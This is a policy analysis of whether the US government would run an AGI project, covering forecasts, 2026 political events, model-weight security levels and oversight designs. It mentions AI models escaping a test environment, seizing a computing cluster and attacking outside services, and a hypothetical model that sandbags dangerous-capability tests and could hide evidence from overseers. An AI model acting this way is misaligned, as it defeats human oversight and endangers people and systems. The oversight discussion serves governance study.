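The organisers also described a possible test for a tenfold speed-up. Some research teams would work for ten weeks without any AI made after 2022, and others would work for one week with the new system. Judges who didn't know which teams had used the new system would then compare the results. Only research on algorithms and model designs counts, not work on chips or the engineering of large training runs.

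On average, the participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. Those ranges averaged 11% to 61%, so the participants thought better information could make such a project look either unlikely or more likely than not.

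They divided the 34% among the five forms of government-led project:

- a consortium, 14%
- a single private contractor, 9%
- a government laboratory, 4%
- a company nationalised partway through the project, 4%
- a company compelled by law to do the work, 3%

The two forms in which the government takes over or compels a single company therefore add up to only 7%. The figure for coercion could be higher, because the consortium category includes cases where some members joined unwillingly. One participant thought a consortium was more likely because OpenAI had promised that if a safety-conscious project got close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

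If there were a government-led project, the participants saw a 46% chance that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of about 16% that one of these agencies runs the project that builds the first such AI. Those who expected military control argued that national security would be the main reason for having a project, and that Congress funds the Pentagon more readily than other departments. Others thought that the Energy Department had better supercomputers, or that a military project would shut out the many foreign researchers at AI companies.

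The participants' most common reason for expecting a government-led project was the threat from China. Their reasons for doubting it would happen were more varied. Some thought officials would prefer to support private companies, and others thought the technology would arrive before a slow government could act. One expected the government to "miss the ball on this in the early stages". Three thought it more likely that the government would acquire the AI after a company had finished it.

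### What history suggests

The organisers also collected 35 American innovations and counted how many came from government-led projects. They sorted the innovations into five groups, each resembling advanced AI in some way.

| Group | Resemblance to advanced AI | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Many industries would use it | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | It is hard to build and the payoff is uncertain | 63% |
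| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | It could cure diseases or help make weapons | 57% |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US gross domestic product in a year | It may need enormous spending | 78% |
| Earlier AI systems | The same companies and methods may lead to it | 23% |

A simple statistical model that weighted the groups equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a range of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the historical data, but their final average was still far below 59%.

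The participants were probably right to discount the history. Those who said which historical group had moved them mentioned megaprojects most often, and that group has since become a poor guide, because governments usually led megaprojects when nobody else could pay, and that is no longer true of AI. One participant also noted that government-led technology projects had become less common since the Cold War. The military comparison points the other way. The organisers later found that the historical groups suggested a 77% chance of military or intelligence control, but they did that analysis too late to show it to the participants.

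The method has other weaknesses. Eleven people is a small group, and the organisers found candidates partly through their own professional networks. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, since the participants' first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, only two studies support the accuracy of this kind of group forecast over decades. The evidence for individual forecasters' accuracy comes from one study of things that, unlike AI, change slowly.

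The strict definition also excludes much of what people mean by a takeover. If the government seized an AI a week after a company finished it, the case would still count as private development in the forecast, even if the government then started its own project and built the first superintelligence.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have answered different questions. In October 2025, before most of the government's disputes with AI companies, 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of a US AI company before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). On another Metaculus question, which the workshop's organisers cite, forecasters gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first transformative AI.

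### Aschenbrenner's predictions so far

Aschenbrenner dated his predictions, so they are easier to check than most. He expected AI to bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. Lichtenberg puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at almost $47 billion in May 2026, about 47 times as much as in early 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google also earn a great deal from renting out computers for AI. The prediction is right for the industry as a whole, though he may have meant individual companies.

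He also expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by then. When he wrote, Claude 3 Opus scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Dubach reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 94.3% by May 2026. He was right about the direction and roughly right about the speed, although exam questions test only part of problem-solving.

His predictions about politics have been less accurate. He expected officials in Washington to grow frightened around 2026 or 2027 and ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Something like this seemed to be starting in June 2026, when President Trump asked AI companies to let the government assess their best models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). But the review is voluntary, and officials cannot use it to block a release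 (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

A few days later, Trump issued a memo telling national security agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This is a step towards the government-run security that Aschenbrenner considered the minimum.

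Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order changes the language of official documents and communications. A federal document about "Super Intelligence" may now concern an ordinary chatbot, so the phrase isn't evidence that officials expect superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

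Six AI companies also signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

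Aschenbrenner also expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to force the government to act. In late September, TIME asked Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that he threatened companies with penalties if their agents did this but repeated his opposition to regulation. A breached website is much less alarming than a disabled power grid, so this was only a weak test of Aschenbrenner's prediction.

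No project had begun by December 2026. The leading companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars for chips and power, and no core team of researchers had moved to a secure site. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, but in November 2025, according to Dubach, the Trump administration authorised 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips for companies there and in Saudi Arabia.

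The prediction has not failed yet, because he said the project would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. He also expected the change to be sudden, as in March 2020, when the government went from playing down Covid to spending trillions within weeks, so a quiet 2026 is only modest evidence against him. But merging rival laboratories takes much longer than sending out relief money, so the project would have to start well before the end of 2028 to be doing much by then.

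### What the government has wanted from AI companies

The programme that sounds most like The Project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project. It brings together the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to train AI for research, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed up as partners. Its purpose is to speed up science, not to build AGI, and it gives the government no say over when those companies train their own leading models and no right to acquire them. It could still make a later project easier to start, because the laboratories and companies would already be used to working together.

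Other government actions have been more forceful but had different motives. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists safety, security, jobs and wealth-sharing among the reasons people give for state control. These reasons require different powers. A government that wants money can take shares, and one that wants a better military can buy or demand access to a finished model. A government needs to control training only if it fears what the next model might do, or who might get it first.

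The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was about military access. Dubach notes that Claude was the first AI model authorised for classified networks. Anthropic also had a $200 million defence contract. Hegseth threatened the company with the Defense Production Act to demand fewer limits on a model it had already built. The administration later banned Anthropic's products, which left the government with less access to advanced AI.

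The dispute is still some evidence for Aschenbrenner's view. Officials threatened a leading AI company with emergency powers in peacetime, which several workshop participants had thought politically unlikely. The dispute also showed that the government may have little leverage over such a company as an ordinary customer. The whole contract was worth about 0.4% of what Anthropic was earning a year by May, so the company could afford to lose it.

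The proposals for public stakes in June 2026 were mostly about sharing wealth. On 2 June Senator Sanders proposed a tax that would put AI companies' stock into a public fund. Lichtenberg reports that the fund would pay dividends to Americans and give them voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he called a partnership. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that his aim was to make the American people rich.

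Sam Altman had been promoting a similar idea in private for months. He also suggested that OpenAI's rivals give up 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

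Sanders's bill comes closest to government control because of the votes and board seats, but it would resemble The Project only if its supporters used those votes to direct training. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the bill as nationalisation that would fuse companies with the state. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said he had been telling technology executives for six months that the government would nationalise their companies. He blamed the executives for boasting that AI let them lay off workers. Voters' anger about jobs could plausibly lead to a takeover, even without any belief in superintelligence.

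Trump told TIME in September that he would not nationalise the leading AI companies. He said he "might" take shares in them, and Stan reports that he cited the roughly $60 billion he said the government had made on its stake in Intel. The administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies, according to the Cato Institute, so owning part of an AI company would fit a wider policy that has little to do with AGI.

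People who fear the technology itself have had less influence on the White House. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight and joined OpenAI in asking Congress for more safeguards. Members of both parties have backed legislation that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Such a law could give the government one of the two powers that define a government-led project.

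Some on the left also call for outright seizure. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. This resembles Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons, but in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman also objects to the industry's growing role in the security state, which Aschenbrenner would put in charge. A coalition could therefore achieve nationalisation and still disagree about who should run the resulting project.

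### What would change the odds

The workshop's 34% looks somewhat too high for the question it asked, given the events of 2026. The president has rejected nationalisation, Congress has funded no project, and AI is improving faster than most forecasters expected, which leaves the government less time to act. However, the threats against Anthropic suggest that coercion would make up a larger share of the remaining chance.

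| Possible event | Effect on the chance of a government-led project | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that China has stolen a leading American model | Higher | Aschenbrenner expects the discovery of Chinese spying to be a major trigger |
| Signs that China is about to overtake American AI | Higher, especially for legal compulsion | Five workshop participants thought a rival's advances would make compulsion more likely |
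| Money from Congress for a large federal training run | Much higher | A project could hire contractors and pay for chips |
| Laws that let officials stop training and entitle them to the finished model | Much higher | Together these powers could meet the definition without a merger |
| A leading company running out of money | Higher | The government could demand control in return for a rescue |
| A court ruling that the Defense Production Act cannot force a company to train a model | Lower | Officials would need a willing company or a new law |
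| A successful public offering by Anthropic | Slightly lower | A takeover would cost more and affect more shareholders |

The 2028 presidential election could raise or lower the estimate, since Trump's answer to TIME does not bind his successor. But the date when AI first speeds up research tenfold may matter more than any of these events.

Suppose the chance of a government-led project is 10% if AGI arrives before 2029 and 50% if it arrives later. If the two periods are equally likely, the overall chance is 30%. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2029, the overall chance falls to 18%. These numbers are only illustrative, but by this reasoning someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of how fast AI is advancing has reason to doubt that the government will be in charge when AGI arrives. The government would be more likely to step in late and try to take over a model that a company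 had already built.

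## Would a national project be harder to steal from or sabotage?

A government that took over a finished model would inherit the company's security and could not undo any earlier theft of the weights. Aschenbrenner claims that the threat of theft alone justifies a government project. That depends on whether the state would guard AI better than companies do, and whether it has to run the project to guard it.

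### What there is to steal or break

RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, concentrated on model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Weights are large files, so a company can slow any theft by keeping them on a few servers and limiting how fast data leaves the building. If a model fills two terabytes and the outgoing connection carries one megabyte a second, copying the model would take about 23 days. Copying a ten-page description of a new training method over the same connection would take a fraction of a second.

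Algorithmic secrets, the methods that make AI training cheaper or more effective, therefore need different protection. They exist in code, chat messages and researchers' heads. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report lists 44 ways to steal such secrets. The experts consulted for it thought that human weaknesses, such as careless talk at conferences, would be useful to every kind of adversary. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means telling each researcher only what their work requires.

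Chips need protection before they reach the data centre, because someone at a factory could alter them. They also hold weights unencrypted while they compute, so they have to be secure against people with physical access. A data centre can be a target for sabotage as well as theft, so it needs guards, spare parts and trustworthy suppliers. Staff can be bribed or threatened, and encryption doesn't protect the weights from employees who need to read them for their work.

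### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access logs and more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, control over every copy of the weights and outside testing |
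| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading states' hackers in most of their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, and four layers |
| SL5 | Leading states' hackers in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone and eight layers |

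Each security level covers every route to the weights, because excellent software security doesn't stop a bribed employee or protect a forgotten copy on a badly guarded server.

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how much priority a state gives to stealing the model. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. Stealing a model that could automate AI research would probably be one of them.

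At SL5, hardware and software come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. The weights get the same level of protection as the government's most sensitive secrets. Security comes before keeping the system running, so engineers can't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. If the pessimists are right, a national project could not keep its weights from China either, and the security case for it mostly disappears.

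### Work towards SL5 since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. In March 2026 it published draft requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security.

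Under the draft, a company would develop its best models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, it would keep the weights in "enclaves", each in a single building, and physical limits on bandwidth would stop anyone from copying them quickly. It would use encrypted drives for larger transfers. These limits could make it impractical to train one model across distant data centres, which a project might otherwise do to pool several companies' chips.

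The design suits a model that its owner uses mainly for research. A company that sells access to its best model over the internet can't also isolate it, and RAND says that serving customers at SL5 will take more research. A government project with no customers would have the advantage of avoiding this problem. But a company can also avoid it by keeping its best research model to itself, and Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to become worth more than sales as companies approach full automation.

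Isolation also prevents distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). As long as a company sells access to its model, rivals can copy the model's capabilities this way even if its weights are secure.

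### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below SL3. By either account, neither company could reliably keep out a capable government.

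The sources are unnamed, but Anthropic has made a similar admission. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of its safety policy, the company says it may be unable to meet its highest security requirements alone and cites RAND's judgement of SL5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that the company now has to protect against insiders and that its recommendations for the industry include SL4.

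A smaller incident shows how much Anthropic's security still had to improve. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took any model weights. Still, Anthropic needed a tip to find these people, who were contractors at data-labelling firms and not Chinese intelligence officers.

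AI companies have been hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed public account of these weaknesses. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security.

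They found that American data centres depend on foreign suppliers that China could influence or control. Most transformer substations contain Chinese parts, and some data-centre components have no supplier outside China. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the controller chips that monitor servers. Almost all the packaging of leading AI chips, the step that joins processors to memory, also took place in Taiwan. Moving this work to America or its allies would take years, and a national project that bought parts in the usual way would have the same weaknesses.

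In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security lead guessed that repairs would take six months to a year. The $2 billion site could have cheaply prevented the simplest version of the attack, but no widely used security assessment that Harris and Harris knew of had covered the threat.

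A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of researchers at the leading companies were born abroad, many of them in China. Former intelligence officials said that China pressures people, including some American citizens, through their relatives and property there. Harris and Harris also heard about careless companies. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let an employee copy valuable weights unnoticed, and said the company left them unfixed for months.

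They worry that a handful of people at the top of the chain of command would end up in charge of superintelligence. They want major decisions to need approval from several leaders, who would be responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI. They also want an oversight team that speaks directly to researchers instead of relying on the researchers' managers. They want both measures in place before the AI becomes powerful enough to need them.

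Harris and Harris recommend that a national project use new data centres far from cities, domestic suppliers, and background checks that are faster and more thorough than the government's. They want a counterintelligence team that attacks adversaries' AI projects as well as defending America's. The government would pay for security and oversight, and private investors would keep funding the AI in return for some of the profits. They also recommend steps that need no national project, such as having the National Security Agency (NSA) help test every leading company's defences and having agencies regularly warn companies about foreign threats.

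Many of their sources are anonymous, and they blacked out passages throughout, including parts of the recommendations. This is reasonable, since the details might help an attacker, but it means readers have to take a lot on trust. They write that the leading AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. That claim rests largely on the judgement of unnamed officials and insiders.

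The public cases Harris and Harris cite include a Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. These cases show that people try to steal from AI companies and sometimes succeed, but none shows that China has obtained a leading model's weights. They also advise assuming that China knows every algorithmic secret the companies have, because such secrets are easy to steal. That is a sensible assumption for planning a defence, but it isn't evidence that China has stolen them.

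### Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project had many of the protections that people now propose for AI. Los Alamos was remote, soldiers guarded it, censors read the mail and the Army investigated the staff. Even so, at least three people there gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born communist who had fled to Britain, arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team. The Americans relied on British vetting. In 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who joined the project at 18, approached the Soviets himself while on leave in New York. David Greenglass, an American soldier who worked as a machinist, supplied sketches. A ban on foreign-born staff would have kept out Fuchs but not Hall or Greenglass. It would also have kept out Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical division, and Enrico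 Fermi.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what their job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on freer discussion there, including a weekly colloquium, because the scientists solved problems faster that way. This openness also let a spy among them learn about work beyond his own. An AI project would face the same choice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strict compartmentalisation to hurt productivity more when the secrets are ideas than when they are model weights.

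The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, whereas a government with enough chips could run a stolen AI model almost immediately. American codebreakers identified Fuchs only after the Soviet test, so for about five years the US government didn't know how badly the project had leaked.

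This is only one project, and a private company might have leaked even more. But the government's later record isn't reassuring either. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management found that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken records from the background checks of 21.5 million people. Such records could help a spy decide whom to bribe or threaten. Government control isn't enough to keep a secret, though it might still help.

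### Does the state have to run the project?

There is good evidence that no AI company can currently protect its weights from a determined government, and that companies will probably need the state's help to do so. Government agencies know about attack methods that the public doesn't. They can also search intelligence records when vetting staff, and arrest or expel foreign spies. But the government could do all of this without leading the project.

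Harris and Harris come close to accepting this. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. They would therefore limit a government department to supervision and monitoring, and have it work closely with the AI companies.

The government could instead help several companies protect themselves. IFP wants the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and government-funded research centres to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. America's nuclear power plants already have a similar arrangement. Private utilities are responsible for guarding the plants, while a federal regulator decides what kind of attack they must withstand and stages mock assaults to test them.

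Companies might not tighten security voluntarily. In an interview with Harris and Harris, a former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders expected at most a light penalty for bad security, while good security might make them lose the race. A rule covering every American company would largely remove the incentive to neglect security, because none would fall behind a less careful domestic rival. The rule would still slow them relative to China, but the same precautions would slow a national project too.

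The security case for a national project is stronger if the means of protection are scarce. If only a few teams can build an SL5 site and trusted chips are in short supply, one project might reach SL5 before three could. Several companies would also give spies more targets.

Having several developers is an advantage against sabotage. A thief needs to succeed only once, but a saboteur who wants to stop American AI development has to disable every leading project. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of disabling any one site. With a single national site, the chance of losing everything is 10%. If three companies have one site each and the attacks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%, although the chance of losing at least one is 27%. In reality the attacks wouldn't be fully independent, since all three sites might contain the same faulty component.

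A national project could spread its work over several sites, but specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between sites would be too vulnerable. Sabotage can also lead to theft. If an attacker destroys the project's only secure site, its leaders must either stop work or move to a site not designed to keep out spies.

### Vetting and time

Strict vetting would exclude some of any project's best people. If a laboratory had 1,000 researchers, half of them foreign-born, and vetting rejected 40% of the foreign-born and 5% of the rest, it would lose 225 of them, nearly a quarter. These rates are invented, but even much lower ones would hurt a project that was racing. Harris and Harris suggest expanding a programme that lets national laboratories give foreign scientists limited access to classified work.

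The people a national project rejected would also take their knowledge with them. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom officials suspected of being a communist. It let him leave for China in 1955, and he later led that country's missile programme.

Companies would face the same drawbacks if they adopted equally strict vetting, so this is an objection to extreme security rather than to government control. The drawbacks may also shrink as AI takes over more research, because a project might then need to vet a hundred people instead of several thousand. But the AI itself could then be an insider threat. IFP says that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Thiergart and colleagues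 recognise this threat but left specific measures against it for a later draft.

Both arrangements may come too late. In early 2025 a security expert told Harris and Harris that reaching even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and massive investment, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Chip designers also need years to add security features. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before or around the time the Task Force hopes companies could be ready for SL5.

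If the government began a national project in early 2027 and took two years to build a secure site, it would finish in 2029, no sooner than the companies might. Until then, it would have to protect the models in their existing buildings. Emergency help for the companies would therefore be worthwhile even to someone who wanted a national project later.

### The research questions

| Question | Progress by late 2026 | What researchers still need |
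|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build an AI data centre that meets SL5? | The Task Force has drafted requirements | A working site that withstands realistic attacks |
| Can companies vet staff well enough? | The Task Force has a five-tier scheme of checks and monitoring | Evidence that it works without government records or new legal powers |
| Can chips protect weights from someone who controls the rest of the machine? | Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer partial protection, and a 2024 research design goes further | Chips on sale that need no help from another processor and resist physical attack |
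| Can a laboratory protect its ideas? | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have defined five levels for this too | Ways to divide up knowledge without crippling research |
| Can developers detect training data that someone has poisoned? | The draft standard requires them to quarantine and review outside data | A reliable method of detection |
| Can distant secure sites share a network? | The draft standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers | Confidence that the best state hackers couldn't get through |

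Most of the progress exists only on paper. Vetting is the question most relevant to a national project, because Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies' own checks on staff can ever be good enough. If those checks can't be, the government could still vet the companies' staff itself.

In a fair test, the same team of hackers and physical-security experts would attack a company site and a government-run site built to the same standard. If companies passed with government help, security would no longer be a reason for the state to control training. If they failed where the government succeeded, or avoided paying for protection even under a rule that covered all of them, the case for a national project would be much stronger. The government would probably classify the detailed results, so outsiders might have to rely on a summary.

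## Who would control the project and who would check them?

The secrecy that protects an AGI project from spies would also exclude many of the people who might check its leaders. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, Congress and military norms more than he trusts chief executives, while Forethought fears that a single project would concentrate too much power for those institutions to restrain. Both could be right. Congress can cut off the project's funding and a judge can rule against it, but only if someone outside learns in time what the project is doing.

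### Seven safety features

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is the most detailed public design for checking a government AGI project. It takes no position on whether the government should run one. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper does not give the number of interviews, so readers can't tell how widely experts share its recommendations. Much of the support for them comes from precedents in other dangerous fields.

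| Feature | What it would involve | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report on a regular schedule, after each large increase in compute and whenever a model shows a listed capability | CRITIC, the government's system for urgent warnings |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run briefly, and longer pauses need senior approval | The cord that Toyota workers pull to stop a production line |
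| A board with binding authority | Civilian experts approve or refuse large training runs and internal uses of new models | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that staff follow the safety rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Special inspectors general, such as the one for Afghan reconstruction |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track China's progress and plan for crises, including a coup by people inside the project | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
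| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with an AI treaty | A 1988 US–Soviet experiment in measuring nuclear tests |
| Limits on automated research | The board caps how far AI may speed up research and how much authority it may have | OpenAI's abandoned superalignment plan, for the safety research |

Staff reports would go to the board, a designated official in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk monitoring team. The risk monitors would estimate the probability of each kind of disaster, and the developers would argue in a written safety case that the next step was acceptable. The board would then vote, and developers would need its approval before pretraining, after pretraining, before using a model internally and before giving it access to more systems, data or compute.

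Going ahead with a training run would require a supermajority, so on a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, any two members could stop it. The fictional committee in AI 2027 voted 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Under the same rule, it would have had to stop.

The geopolitics division and the verification project are meant to make stopping a realistic choice. Developers have a reason to exaggerate how close China is, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate analysts to make that estimate. If the board stopped the project, the president would need something to offer China, and a treaty is easier to propose when inspectors can check compliance. The verification laboratory would be outside the secret project, so its staff would need less clearance and could work with foreign scientists.

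The cap on automated research helps the board keep up with the project. If AI made research 30 times faster, overseers might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A board that met once a month would face as much new progress at each meeting as used to take two and a half years.

Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which inspects nuclear weapons sites. That board has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department can reject its recommendations, so an AGI board would need a law giving it binding powers like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though only over technical safety. The president and other officials would still decide what to do with the AI.

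Finding members would be hard because people disagree about who counts as an expert on catastrophic AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had never heard of basic ideas in the field.

Keeping the board's members in office might be harder. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires, and in June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Supreme Court repeatedly let him remove members of independent agencies that year while their lawsuits continued. A president who wanted a training run to go ahead could likewise dismiss members of an AGI board, whatever powers Congress had given it.

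### A warning before a training run

Suppose an engineer finds on a Monday that the project's newest model deliberately fails tests of dangerous skills when it detects that it is being tested. The project is due to start training the model's successor that Friday.

If this kind of deception is on the list of reportable capabilities, the engineer reports it at once. The engineer could send an urgent warning through a version of CRITIC, the system the government set up in 1959 to get critical intelligence to the White House quickly. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. In the AGI version, the National Security Agency would send the engineer's message to the president and the project's overseers at the same time.

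If the risk monitors raise their estimate, the developers have until the board's vote to explain the finding, and they may not be able to. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than today's, so following the design would delay AGI. A government that had started the project to win a race would be under pressure to accept a weaker safety case.

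If training starts on Friday anyway, the engineer can stop it by asking a designated senior colleague. The colleague stays away from the model while on this duty, so the model can't talk them out of acting. The engineer sends the auditors and risk monitors a justification within an hour. If they find it credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board decides whether to resume training.

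False alarms would probably interrupt little of the training. If each of 500 technical staff raised one every two years, there would be about 250 a year, and if each stopped training for an hour, training would be paused about 3% of the time. A saboteur could abuse the power to stop training, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff only request a pause. That would give better protection against spies but slow the response to an emergency.

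The warning could be stopped or delayed at several points. The engineer's manager might blame a badly designed test and decide the finding isn't reportable. The engineer could then use a dissent channel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three experts outside the engineer's chain of command review the complaint. A surrogate can present it to keep the engineer anonymous. But the design sets no deadline for the panel, so training might start before the panel finishes its review. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests drawing the panel from the audit team, so managers who had captured the audit team could block both routes.

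The model itself might hide the evidence if the developers used it to analyse test results or draft the safety case. The limits on automated research should prevent this, but only if someone still enforces them in the last days before a deadline.

Congress does not get the warning. It might learn of the problem from an inspector general's report, which comes out only twice a year. An engineer who told legislators directly would rely on a law that protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, which is hard to prove about a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The law also does not cover contractors working for intelligence agencies, which might be running the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

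### The argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that a secret project can be safe, however good its internal checks are. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it. He expects them to keep AGI secret for longer because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

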